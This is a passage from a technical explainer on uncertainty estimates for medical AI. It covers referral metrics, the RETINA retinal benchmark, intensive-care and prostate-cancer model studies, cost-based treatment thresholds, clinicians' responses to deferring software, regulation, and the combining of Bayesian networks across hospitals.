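Over the first half of the referrals, the ensemble's accuracy rose by five points while its AUC fell by three. This happens because AUC measures how well the model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, and referral changes which patients remain.

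| Probability of disease | Healthy patients | Ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 480 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 270 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 158 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 12 |

Over all 1,000 patients, accuracy is 92% and AUC is 0.92. The clinic refers the 500 patients in the two middle rows. The model is right about 492 of the remaining 500, so accuracy rises to 98.4%. But only 20 ill patients remain, and eight of them have the same score as the healthy ones. AUC counts each tie as half a correct ranking, so it falls to (12 + 4) / 20 = 0.80.

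Referral clearly helped in this example, because the number of ill patients whom nobody reviews fell from 30 to 8. The falling AUC does not prove that referral did harm, but it shows that the model misses 40% of the ill patients it still handles alone, which the 98.4% accuracy hides. In RETINA, both AUC and accuracy were poor at 70% referral, so the failure there was real.

The ordinary AUC, computed without referral, hid the problem for the same reason. The eight ill patients whom the model confidently calls healthy are 4% of all ill patients, so they can lower the ordinary AUC by at most 0.04. AUC also depends only on the order of the probabilities, not on how certain the model is. The deep ensemble's ordinary AUC was higher on the Indian photographs (94.2%) than on the US ones (90.3%). Britain's National Health Service requires such systems to catch at least 85% of ill patients and clear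 at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout models met that standard on the US photographs, but nearly every method met it on the Indian ones. A hospital that checked only AUC and this standard would have concluded that the models transferred well. Band and colleagues ruled out a difference in the share of ill patients as the cause of the higher AUC and suspect the cameras or the patients' demographics.

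### The mean-field exception

The mean-field BNN performed well on the Indian photographs, although in theory this approximation understates uncertainty between groups of data. Before referral, it made more errors than the ensemble (159 per 1,000 against 125), but after 70% of cases were referred, it had fewer left (22 against 30).

It is not clear why. The team changed the standard ELBO so that its KL term penalized only the width of each weight's distribution and not its mean. The result also did not extend to the closely related radial version, which scales the noise in its random weights so that a sampled network stays much nearer to the average one. In a layer with 10,000 weights, ordinary Gaussian noise has a typical length of 100 and radial noise a length of about 1. The radial version had the lowest accuracy of all on the Indian photographs, and its AUC fell to 66.4% after 70% referral.

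The mean-field BNN's uncertainty also barely distinguished the Indian photographs from the US ones. By chance, an Indian photograph would have higher total entropy than a US one in 50% of comparisons. The figure was 51.2% for the mean-field BNN, 41.7% for the deep ensemble, and 37.6% for both the plain network and dropout. The ensemble, plain network and dropout thus tended to be more certain about the Indian photographs than about the familiar US ones. These figures use total entropy, so they do not show whether the epistemic part alone would have done better.

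### More severe disease

RETINA's other test reversed much of the ranking. The team trained models on photographs with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 with severe or proliferative disease, the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow. Every patient in this test set is ill, so accuracy is the share the model detects.

Monte Carlo dropout caught 86.4% of cases with no referral and 99.5% of the remaining cases after referring half the patients. The plain network rose from 74.4% to 93.2%, the deep ensemble from 74.5% to 89.8%, and the mean-field BNN from 71.5% to 86.7%. Monte Carlo dropout was therefore the best method here, although it had ranked near the bottom on the Indian photographs, and the method that had held up on those photographs did worse than the plain network. The plain and mean-field networks also missed some severe cases while reporting low uncertainty,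 which no referral threshold would catch.

### Intensive-care records

Tables of measurements give a different test, because each input has a clear meaning. In *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) predicted death in hospital from 17 kinds of measurement taken during the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data covered 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. They compared an ensemble of 33 transformers of various sizes with a transformer that had two Bayesian layers near the output. Transformers are networks that weigh every item in a sequence against every other. The ensemble's AUC was 0.868 and the Bayesian version's was 0.862, about the same as the best earlier model on this task.

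The team then removed the half of the patients with the highest uncertainty and recalculated the AUC. Each cell shows the change.

| Measure used to rank patients | Ensemble | BNN |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | +0.075 | +0.073 |
| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.037 |
| Mutual information, ranked among patients with similar predicted risk | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Spread of the raw scores | −0.056 | −0.092 |

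Mutual information tended to be highest for patients with middling predicted risks, whom total entropy would also refer. When the team removed this overlap by grouping patients by predicted risk and ranking them only within each group, almost all of the benefit of mutual information in the second row disappeared. The members' disagreement therefore added very little information beyond the predicted risk.

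Lindenmeyer and colleagues blame the way networks fill gaps in the data. Training does not reward a ReLU network for keeping spare capacity where there are no patients. They argue that Adam, a common training algorithm, makes this worse because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so even rarely used weights end up helping to fit the existing data. In an artificial example, they trained a network on clusters of points that alternated between high and low values. When they deleted some of the clusters, the network fitted a straight line between the remaining ones. If every ensemble member fits nearly the same line, their predictions will be similar in the gap.

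Beyond the edge of the data, the ensemble members eventually diverge because the effect of small differences in their slopes grows with distance. The team considers the gaps between known groups of patients more important in medicine. Other checks can easily catch an impossible blood pressure, but a patient with a rare combination of plausible measurements falls into one of these gaps.

The experiment on real patients is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because all the test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients. There may have been little epistemic uncertainty to detect. Testing the claim requires patients unlike those in the training data.

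### Distance-aware models

The same group, at Leipzig University, later compared ensembles with a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). This network is designed to be distance aware, meaning that it is less certain the further a patient's data are from the training data.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar outputs. Suppose it has been trained on one patient, with a numerical outcome and a prior variance of 1. For a new patient at distance d, the variance of the prediction is

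variance = 1 − k² / (1 + s²), where k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the noise in the outcome and ℓ is the distance over which patients count as similar. With ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.1, the variance is 0.09 at distance 0, 0.67 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. The variance depends on the distance to the training patient but not on that patient's outcome, which does not appear in the formula. Far from all the data, the prediction also returns to its prior value, while an ensemble's prediction continues along the trend its members learned at the edge of the training data.

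SNGP replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and computes the variances with the Laplace approximation. On its own, this would, like last-layer Laplace, fail to distinguish inputs with the same features. Spectral normalization counters this by limiting how far each layer's weights can stretch its input. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes by at most half as much as the input does, two patients who enter a layer at distance d leave it between 0.5d and 1.5d apart. They therefore cannot end up at the same point, but the guarantee weakens with depth, and after four such layers the distance can be anywhere from 0.06d to 5.1d.

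*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) tested this on the intensive-care task with an ensemble of eight transformers and a set of four SNGP transformers. Both had an AUC of about 0.85. To create unfamiliar patients, the researchers replaced anywhere from a few to all of the entries in a patient's record with random numbers or with real entries from other patients. They flagged a patient as unfamiliar if the uncertainty was higher than for 70% of unaltered test patients.

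| | Ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Altered patients missed, random numbers | 1.6% | under 0.7% |
| Altered patients missed, other patients' entries | 33.7% | 22.3% |

SNGP was better on both, but the ensemble still did clearly better than chance. The threshold flags 30% of ordinary patients, so flagging patients at random at the same rate would have missed 70% of the altered ones. A 30% false-alarm rate is too high for most wards. Some of the misses are hardly failures, since swapping one normal heart rate for another may leave the patient looking much the same. The researchers also warn that swapping can create patients who could not exist. SNGP's guarantee was incomplete here because the attention step, in which a transformer compares the items in a sequence, has no widely accepted distance-preserving form.

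### Prostate-cancer deaths

Blattmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on 7,664 men diagnosed with prostate cancer during PLCO, a large US screening trial. The task was to predict whether each man would die of the disease within 13 years, as 536 (7%) did. The models used 34 features, including tumor stage, blood tests, other illnesses and smoking. A BNN, an ensemble of 500 small networks and an SNGP each had an AUC of 0.86 and a calibration error of 0.011.

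All three also ranked patients well by total uncertainty, with loss rising steadily from the most certain patients to the least certain. They differed only on epistemic uncertainty, measured as the spread of the raw scores. SNGP's predictions were worse for patients with high epistemic uncertainty, as they should be. The BNN and the ensemble showed the reverse, with the most accurate predictions for the patients with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

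The researchers trace this to the shape of the training loss. When a predicted risk p is close to 0 or 1, shifting the raw score barely changes the loss, so training leaves the score loosely fixed. Its variance is then roughly proportional to

1 / (p(1 − p))

This equals 4 at a risk of 50% and 51 at a risk of 2%. Men at 2% risk therefore get about 13 times the variance of men at 50% risk, although the models are nearly always right about the low-risk men. The pattern also explains why ranking by raw scores lowered the AUC in the intensive-care study.

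Part of the trouble may lie in the choice of measure. A small change in the raw score changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so the variance of the probability is about [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of the score. Jain and Bates approximate mutual information as the variance of the probability divided by 2p(1 − p), which makes it about p(1 − p)/2 times the variance of the score. Mutual information therefore still depends on the predicted risk when the score variance is fixed, and it did vary with predicted risk in the intensive-care data. Blattmann and colleagues think that moving from scores to probabilities does not solve the problem. Even so, it seems unwise to use the spread of an ensemble's raw scores to choose which patients to refer.

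### Do these findings carry over to images?

The case for SNGP rests largely on one group's work with patient records. RETINA supports part of that case, since the deep ensemble was more certain about Indian photographs than about US ones. But RETINA also shows that results for one kind of BNN may not apply to another, because the radial version failed there and the ordinary Gaussian version did not. The Leipzig group used the radial version in both its intensive-care and prostate studies, so its results may be weak evidence about mean-field BNNs in general.

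RETINA did not include an SNGP. The most similar method it tested was the function-space BNN, which also places its prior on the network's outputs. That model had no clear advantage over the deep ensemble on the Indian photographs. After 70% referral, its accuracy was 89.8% against the ensemble's 90.1%, and it was barely better at recognizing the photographs as foreign (42.2% against 41.7%). This is only indirect evidence about SNGPs because the function-space BNN, unlike an SNGP, does nothing to preserve distances between inputs.

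Distance is also harder to interpret for images. Men with similar tumor stages and blood tests are similar in ways that matter for their prognosis, but two photographs of the same eye can be far apart pixel by pixel because of the lighting. Spectral normalization would preserve that difference along with the relevant ones. An SNGP would probably flag many of the Indian photographs because of the camera, including those it classifies correctly. That might suit a hospital installing a new scanner, but it would create a lot of work for one that wants to refer only the doubtful cases.

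### How much better than a plain network?

A plain network's softmax probability is already an uncertainty estimate, so a method that needs several networks has to beat it to be worth using. The figures below, calculated from RETINA's accuracies, are the percentage of each model's errors removed by referring the half of cases it was least certain about. Random referral would remove 50%.

| Method | US photographs | Indian photographs | Severe disease |
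|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 82% | 55% | 87% |
| Deep ensemble | 86% | 70% | 80% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86% | 55% | 98% |
| Mean-field BNN | 81% | 75% | 77% |

On patients like those in its training data, the plain network is nearly as good as the others. The ensemble has a substantial advantage when the data come from a new country and new cameras. On severe disease, the plain network did better than the ensemble, but its results varied enough between training runs that the two may be equal.

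Aydoğan and Cantürk (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition*, found no advantage for dropout or an ensemble of three over a plain network on a smaller problem. They used the signal from one forearm muscle sensor, the kind that would control a simple artificial hand, to tell apart four hand movements and rest in 83 healthy people. Each person was tested with a model trained on the others. The plain network was right 51.1% of the time, and neither alternative was significantly better. Answering only the most confident half of cases raised accuracy to 68.3%, and answering only the most confident 30% raised it to 83.9%. The plain network and dropout did equally well, and the plain network had the lowest calibration error.

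Most of that improvement came from rest periods, the easy class. At 50% coverage the model still made predictions for 97.5% of them and was almost always right, while its accuracy on actual movements was only 46.5%. The method also failed to transfer to a second dataset of 40 people, where the model's uncertainty about a person had almost no correlation with its accuracy for that person (0.047).

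*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of 53 papers mostly on brain, heart and muscle signals, takes a position between these. It recommends deep ensembles followed by recalibration such as temperature scaling, and its authors knew of no method that consistently does better. The 2026 thyroid ultrasound study mentioned earlier uses both. The review also found that a plain network's probabilities are often quite good, and it recommends that every study include a plain network for comparison, which few of the 53 papers did.

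The review's evidence for ensembles under distribution shift is fairly thin, coming mainly from results on ordinary photographs and a study by Xia and colleagues in which ensembles beat dropout on coughs, breathing sounds and heart rhythms. Its search covered only work before 2024, so it does not include the Leipzig studies. The review and the Leipzig studies also disagree less than they seem to. The Leipzig group showed that an ensemble's disagreement is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, but its total uncertainty ranked patients well in both of their datasets. The review accepts that current methods cannot reliably separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

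### What decides the outcome

Networks for tables and short signals are small enough that a hospital can run an ensemble of 500 members, or even sample from the posterior. The biosignal review found only one study that compared posterior sampling with an ensemble for classification. That study decoded imagined movements from brain signals, and sampling was better with one network design and not significantly different with another. For images, a hospital can run only a few members, so the choice between a plain ensemble and its alternatives matters more.

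In RETINA, the methods that did best on images from new cameras were not the ones that did best on more severe disease, so a hospital should test methods on the kind of shift it expects. Tuning on even a modest local sample can help. Adding 733 Indian photographs to the data used to choose each method's settings, but not to the training data, raised the radial BNN's accuracy on the other Indian photographs from 71.8% to 85.4%. The deep ensemble's accuracy hardly changed, so it is the safer choice for a hospital that has no local cases to tune on.

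A newer approach trains the ensemble to handle distribution shift. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that disagreement between random starts mostly reflects accidents of training. They instead train each member on a different share of the hardest examples in every batch. With five members, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. The hard examples often come from groups that are rare in the training data, so each member is trained for a different degree of shift. The ensemble then gives a range for each diagnosis, from the lowest member's probability to the highest. Wang and colleagues report better selective prediction than a standard deep ensemble, including on medical tasks. In clinical datasets, however, the hardest examples may simply be the mislabeled ones.

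**Missing values.** Intensive-care staff record some variables far more often than others. In the MIMIC-III data, nurses recorded heart rate about 44 times per patient in 48 hours on average, but capillary refill (how fast color returns to a pressed fingertip) only 0.17 times. The transformers received whatever entries existed, and the prostate models received a flag for each missing number. In both cases the pattern of missing values is part of the input, so a hospital that orders fewer tests causes a distribution shift even if its patients are the same. The altered-patient experiment replaced entries but never deleted any, so it didn't test whether uncertainty rises when a record has fewer entries.

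When deaths are rare, accuracy after referral is a poor measure of how well a model identifies the patients who die. In the prostate data, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 93% accurate. The definition of uncertainty also affects who gets referred. Entropy is highest at a predicted risk of 50%, but Blattmann and colleagues counted a man as most uncertain when his predicted risk equaled the 7% average, because his records had then given the model no information. A man with a 40% risk has nearly the highest possible entropy, but their measure treats his prediction as well supported because his records raised the odds of death almost ninefold. Referring by entropy would send him to a clinician, while their measure would send the men with average risk first. With either measure, the hospital needs to count how many of the men who later died had not been reviewed by a clinician.

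## How should an uncertainty estimate change a clinical decision?

Which of those men a clinician should review depends on how uncertain each prediction is, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and what the clinician could learn from the review.

### The treatment threshold

Suppose that failing to treat a pneumothorax costs 10 units, treating a healthy patient costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the unit can be anything. If a patient has a pneumothorax with probability p, leaving the patient untreated costs 10p on average and treating costs 1 − p. Treatment is the cheaper choice when

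10p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. For any pair of costs, the threshold is

p* = cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of missed disease)

If a false alarm and a missed disease are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability of disease, the usual cutoff for reporting a model's accuracy. If a missed disease is 100 times worse, the threshold is about 1%.

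The networks may give different values of p. Both costs are linear in p, so averaging the cost over the networks gives the same result as calculating it from the average probability. When the only options are to treat or not, the decision therefore depends on the average probability and not on how much the networks disagree. Patients A and B from the first section both have an average probability of 50%. For each, the average cost is 0.5 with treatment and 5 without, so the clinician treats both.

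### What an expert's opinion is worth

Disagreement between networks starts to matter when someone can find out which one is right. For patient B, two networks gave 0.05, one gave 0.5 and two gave 0.95. If an expert established that a network giving 0.05 was right, the clinician would leave the patient untreated, at an average cost of 0.5 instead of 0.95. If one of the others was right, the clinician would treat as before, at a cost of 0.5 or 0.05. Averaged over the five networks, the cost with the expert's help is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.32, compared with 0.5 without it, so the expert's help is worth up to 0.18 units for B. It is worth nothing for A, because all five networks give the same probability.

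The table adds patient C, who has the five estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 used earlier, and patient D, who is at low risk but has an outlying estimate from one network.

| Patient | Five estimates | Average | Cost without the expert | Cost with the expert | Value of the expert | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
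| C | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

C and D have almost the same mutual information, but an expert is useful for D and not for C. All of C's estimates are above the 9% treatment threshold, so the clinician would treat C whichever network was right. D's average is below 9%, so the clinician would not treat D, but that would be a mistake if the one network with an estimate above 9% was right. An expert is more useful for D than for B, although D's mutual information is an eighth of B's and D's total entropy is the lowest of the four. The expert's usefulness depends on whether the networks' estimates fall on different sides of the threshold.

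This calculation assumes that one of the five networks is right, that each is equally likely to be right, and that the expert can identify the right one without error. Real experts make mistakes, so 0.18 is an upper limit on the value of an expert who reads only the same film. The first assumption is the weakest. If all five networks learned the same shortcut, they agree on a wrong probability, and the calculation gives the expert's opinion a value of zero for a patient who badly needs it.

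Disagreement between the networks does not change the value of a CT scan that shows for certain whether there is a pneumothorax. With that scan the clinician makes no mistakes, and the saving is 0.5 for both A and B. In general, the saving is the smaller of 10p and 1 − p, which again depends only on the average probability p. The value of an imperfect test also depends only on p, provided that its errors are unrelated to which network is right. Disagreement is therefore a reason to ask for a second reading of the film, but the decision to order a scan depends on the average probability.

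If the scan itself adds r units of loss, the clinician should withhold treatment without scanning when 10p is below r, and treat without scanning when 1 − p is below r. With r = 0.2, only patients with p between 2% and 80% get the scan.

These rules need a probability, and some systems don't provide one. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees that the set contains the true one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) compares these sets with calibrated probabilities and finds no clear account of how the sets affect people's decisions. A patient with a 5% chance of pneumothorax and a patient with a 20% chance could both get a set containing only "no pneumothorax", although by the thresholds above the clinician should treat the second.

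### A complete referral policy

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* combines a limit on disagreement among networks with two probability thresholds to decide whether a lump in the thyroid needs a fine-needle biopsy. The team trained five networks of the same design from different random seeds on TN5000, a public set of 5,000 images, 3,574 of which show a malignant lump. They calibrated each network on 200 images held out of training and chose the thresholds on another 400. They repeated the procedure five times so that every image was used once as a test case.

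The policy has four steps:

1. If the mutual information between the five networks is above a limit, a radiologist reviews the image. The team chose the limit so that 80% of the 400 images fell below it.
2. If the average probability of malignancy is below a lower threshold, the software suggests no biopsy. The team used the highest threshold at which at least 98% of the cleared images were benign.
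3. If the average reaches an upper threshold, the software recommends a biopsy. This was the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the recommended biopsies were for malignant lumps.
4. A radiologist reviews everything in between.

The first step has a strict limit of 0.007 to 0.011 nats, depending on the repetition. If the five estimates average a probability of 50%, their standard deviation can be at most 6 or 7 percentage points.

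The team then trained a final ensemble on TN5000, froze it along with its calibration and thresholds, and applied it to 614 images from another public collection, TN3K. Its AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.938 in the internal test, and its calibration error was 0.190, compared with 0.014. For this test, the team had chosen a stricter limit that accepted only 50% of the tuning images, and they also reported results at the original 80% setting.

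| | TN5000, 80% setting | TN3K, 80% setting | TN3K, 50% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsy suggested | 443 (8.9%) | 6 (1.0%) | 6 (1.0%) |
| Biopsy recommended | 3,000 (60.0%) | 221 (36.0%) | 94 (15.3%) |
| Sent to a radiologist | 1,557 (31.1%) | 387 (63.0%) | 514 (83.7%) |
| Malignant images wrongly cleared | 14 of 3,574 | 0 of 236 | 0 of 236 |
| Recommended biopsies that were malignant | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |

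The study's headline review rates are 31.1% and 83.7%, but part of the increase comes from using a stricter setting for the second. With the same setting, the rate rose from 31.1% to 63.0%.

In the internal test, the 14 missed cancers were 0.4% of the malignant images but 3% of the cleared images, so the share of cleared images that were benign fell slightly short of the 98% target. The policy also cleared only 30% of the benign images and sent 60% to the radiologist. Nearly three-quarters of the images in TN5000 are malignant, whereas most thyroid nodules in practice are benign. The team calculated that if 5% were malignant, 99.95% of the cleared images would be benign, but only 29% of the recommended biopsies would find cancer.

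Mutual information was the weakest of the three uncertainty scores the team tried. When they used the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction instead, the review rate was about the same (32.3%) and the share of malignant images wrongly cleared fell from 0.39% to 0.14%. The difference is about nine images, too few to be sure of, but the softmax score was also clearly better at ranking errors. With that score, a single network did nearly as well as the ensemble, with a review rate of 33.3% and 0.26% of malignant images wrongly cleared.

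A bigger worry is that the lower threshold ranged from 1% to 38% across the five repetitions. By the cost rule above, it should equal the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed cancer, and that ratio should not vary so much between sets of images. The threshold varied because the 98% target applies to the cleared images as a group, so a few risky images can be cleared along with many safe ones, and because 400 images contain few low-probability cases to tune on. A hospital would do better to choose the lower threshold from its own estimate of the costs and then check that the probabilities below it are accurate for local patients.

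### Safe failure or useless tool?

On TN3K the software cleared no cancers and left most of the work to radiologists, which is roughly the right behavior for a model that no longer fits its patients. But it cleared only six images, so the evidence that it is safe is weak. Even if 30% of the images it clears were malignant, six cleared images would all be benign 12% of the time.

The failure was also not entirely safe, because the share of recommended biopsies that found cancer fell well below the 95% target. At the 80% setting, the software recommended a biopsy for 22% of the benign lumps, compared with 10% internally. A missed cancer was counted as ten times as harmful as a needless biopsy, so these mistakes are the less serious kind, but they still put patients through an unnecessary neck biopsy.

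The frozen policy saved almost no work. At the 50% setting, it gave a recommendation on 100 of the 614 images, but 94 of those were for a biopsy, which a doctor would presumably want to check first, so only six images could go unread.

The review rate is the most useful output here. The team had set the limit so that half of the images would pass, but only a fifth did. At that rate, about 10 of the first 50 images at a new hospital would pass instead of 25, and the staff could notice that without waiting for biopsy results. They could stop using the software until someone had recalibrated it on local images. This alarm works only if the model's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar patients. RETINA's deep ensemble tended to give more certain predictions for the Indian photographs than for the US ones, so a limit on its total entropy would have let more of the Indian photographs through.

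The study also has no record of what radiologists would have decided about the images sent to them, so it can't show whether patients would have been better off.

### Do clinicians treat a referral as neutral?

Most evaluations collect the clinicians' and the model's answers separately, then calculate what would have happened by assuming that each handled its own share of the cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) reports encouraging results from this method for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury visible on chest X-rays. The model was unsure about 20.8% of the X-rays, and on those the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%. The physicians were unsure about 5.6%, and on those the model was right 79.4% of the time and the physicians 62.6%. Both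 were unsure about only 1.7%.

The calculation assumes that physicians who know the software has declined to answer will decide as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a preregistered experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have more than one of these at once, and each has its own standard treatment.

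Each clinician decided three cases alone and then six with software that scored each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two versions of the software. The first showed every score. The second withheld the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones for realism, and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so this mechanism was much better than any uncertainty estimate in actual use. The table covers only the decisions for which the second version would have withheld the score.

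| | No software | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores returned needless treatments to their level without software, but missed treatments remained as common as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. If one missed treatment counts as much as ten needless ones, the 11 extra misses per 100 needed treatments would count as much as 110 needless treatments. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake for this condition.

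The cases without software always came first, so tiredness might explain some of the rise. It can't explain why withholding the scores didn't reduce misses compared with showing wrong ones, because both groups followed the same order. The researchers suggest that clinicians took a withheld score to mean that the cause was absent, although each had ticked a box confirming that the software might or might not have predicted it. Alternatively, the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily.

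Among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the software withheld scores than when they had no software. Among the 78 who had used it, the rate was 2 points higher. This is only weak evidence that training would help, because the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups statistically.

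These results apply only partly to the thyroid policy. The misreading could arise because Jabbour's clinicians saw some scores and not others, whereas the thyroid software withholds its whole answer. But the thyroid policy would leave the radiologist with many images that the software had neither cleared nor recommended for biopsy, and there would be far more of them at a new hospital. The radiologist would also learn very little about any one image from a message that appears on 84% of them.

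### Showing the uncertainty next to the answer

A system can also give every answer and display its uncertainty. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which 30 pharmacists checked mock prescriptions for filling errors. With software that displayed its confidence, they decided faster and were better protected against bad advice to approve the wrong drug. With software that gave only its answer, they were slowest, and their performance fell when the advice was bad. Displaying uncertainty could also prompt unnecessary double-checks, which the researchers considered an acceptable tradeoff for avoiding wrong medication.

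The results were less favorable in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a breast ultrasound study in which 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, worked with a model that was right 81% of the time. When the model displayed a confidence below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer, as one would hope. When it displayed 90% or more, their accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points compared with showing no confidence. The researchers attribute this to overreliance. The result looks fragile because everyone saw the versions in the same order, and the estimated fall in accuracy at low confidence was larger (8.7 points) but not statistically significant.

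Several studies measure clinicians' trust in a model without checking whether that trust was justified. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed software outlines of infected tissue on MRI scans. Displaying the uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the review time from 45 to 39 seconds. That is an improvement if the outlines were good, but not if the physicians simply stopped looking sooner. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 10 of 57 studies described overreliance or related biases, while others reported that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing the software make a mistake.

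Clinicians seem to want to know when a model is uncertain. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians thought the model could be put into use only if it notified them when not to trust it.

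Referring uncertain cases to a clinician does not catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing a system's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but reporting its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident and wrong. A hospital with enough films with confirmed diagnoses could produce such a figure from its own records, for instance that the model was right on 31 of the 40 most similar films. The abstract does not describe the participants as clinicians, so it is unclear whether the benefit holds on a ward.

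How often software gives advice can also affect whether people accept it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people advice on personal finance, but withheld it from some of them on randomly chosen decisions. People who considered themselves experts became more likely to accept the advice they did get, apparently because constant recommendations were tiring to weigh up, while the others tended to accept less. If clinicians behave the same way, a senior radiologist and a trainee might need different referral rates, but no clinical study has tested that.

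### What regulators ask makers to disclose

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Their makers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is, which known circumstances could change that, and how to interpret its output. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These rules do not require an uncertainty estimate for the individual patient. In Gurney's experiment, this kind of accuracy information did not improve decisions, and the requirement about overreliance does not cover the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues found.

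US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but it doesn't exempt software that analyzes medical images. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices on what to document in a marketing submission and how to manage a device from design through maintenance. FDA guidance is a recommendation, so a maker can propose another approach. The draft came later than the agency had planned, which was fiscal 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). In August 2026, the FDA also asked for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots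 next year* that AI is again among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

Clinicians need guidance on what to do with an uncertain result, which disclosure to a regulator doesn't provide. In Mingels and Penders's (2026) reanalysis of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, the clinicians described limited legal and organizational support for responding to uncertainty or errors in AI systems. A hospital that sets a referral threshold therefore also has to decide who reads the referred cases, how much time they get, and who is responsible if a case the software cleared turns out to be cancer.

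## Why can hospitals not simply average their Bayesian neural networks?

The thyroid software referred most images to radiologists when they came from a different collection. One remedy is to train on data from several hospitals. With ordinary networks, the server can average the weights that the hospitals return, as FedAvg does. With Bayesian neural networks, each hospital returns a distribution over the weights. There are several ways to average distributions, and most do not give the posterior that the hospitals would have obtained by pooling their data.

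### The exact rule

Suppose K hospitals hold separate datasets D₁ to D_K, and the labels are independent once the weights w are fixed. The probability of all the labels is then the product of the hospitals' likelihoods, so

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(D₁ | w) × … × p(D_K | w)

Each hospital computes a local posterior from its own films, p(w | D_k) ∝ p(w) p(D_k | w). Its likelihood is therefore proportional to its local posterior divided by the prior. Substituting this for every hospital puts K copies of the prior in the denominator, and the one in the numerator cancels one of them:

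p(w | D) ∝ [ p(w | D₁) × … × p(w | D_K) ] / p(w)^(K−1)

The division is needed because every local posterior already contains the prior. Write N(m, v) for a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Suppose ten hospitals share the prior N(0, 1) for some weight, and each hospital's films alone would give N(2, 1). Each local posterior is then N(1, 0.5). Multiplying the ten gives N(1, 0.05), which counts the prior ten times. Dividing by the prior nine times gives N(1.82, 0.09), the same posterior that the pooled films would give.

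In principle this takes a single round of communication, as *Robust One Round Federated Learning with Predictive Space Bayesian Inference* (2022) points out. If the prior is flat, the denominator disappears and the joint posterior is the product of the local posteriors.

### One weight, two hospitals

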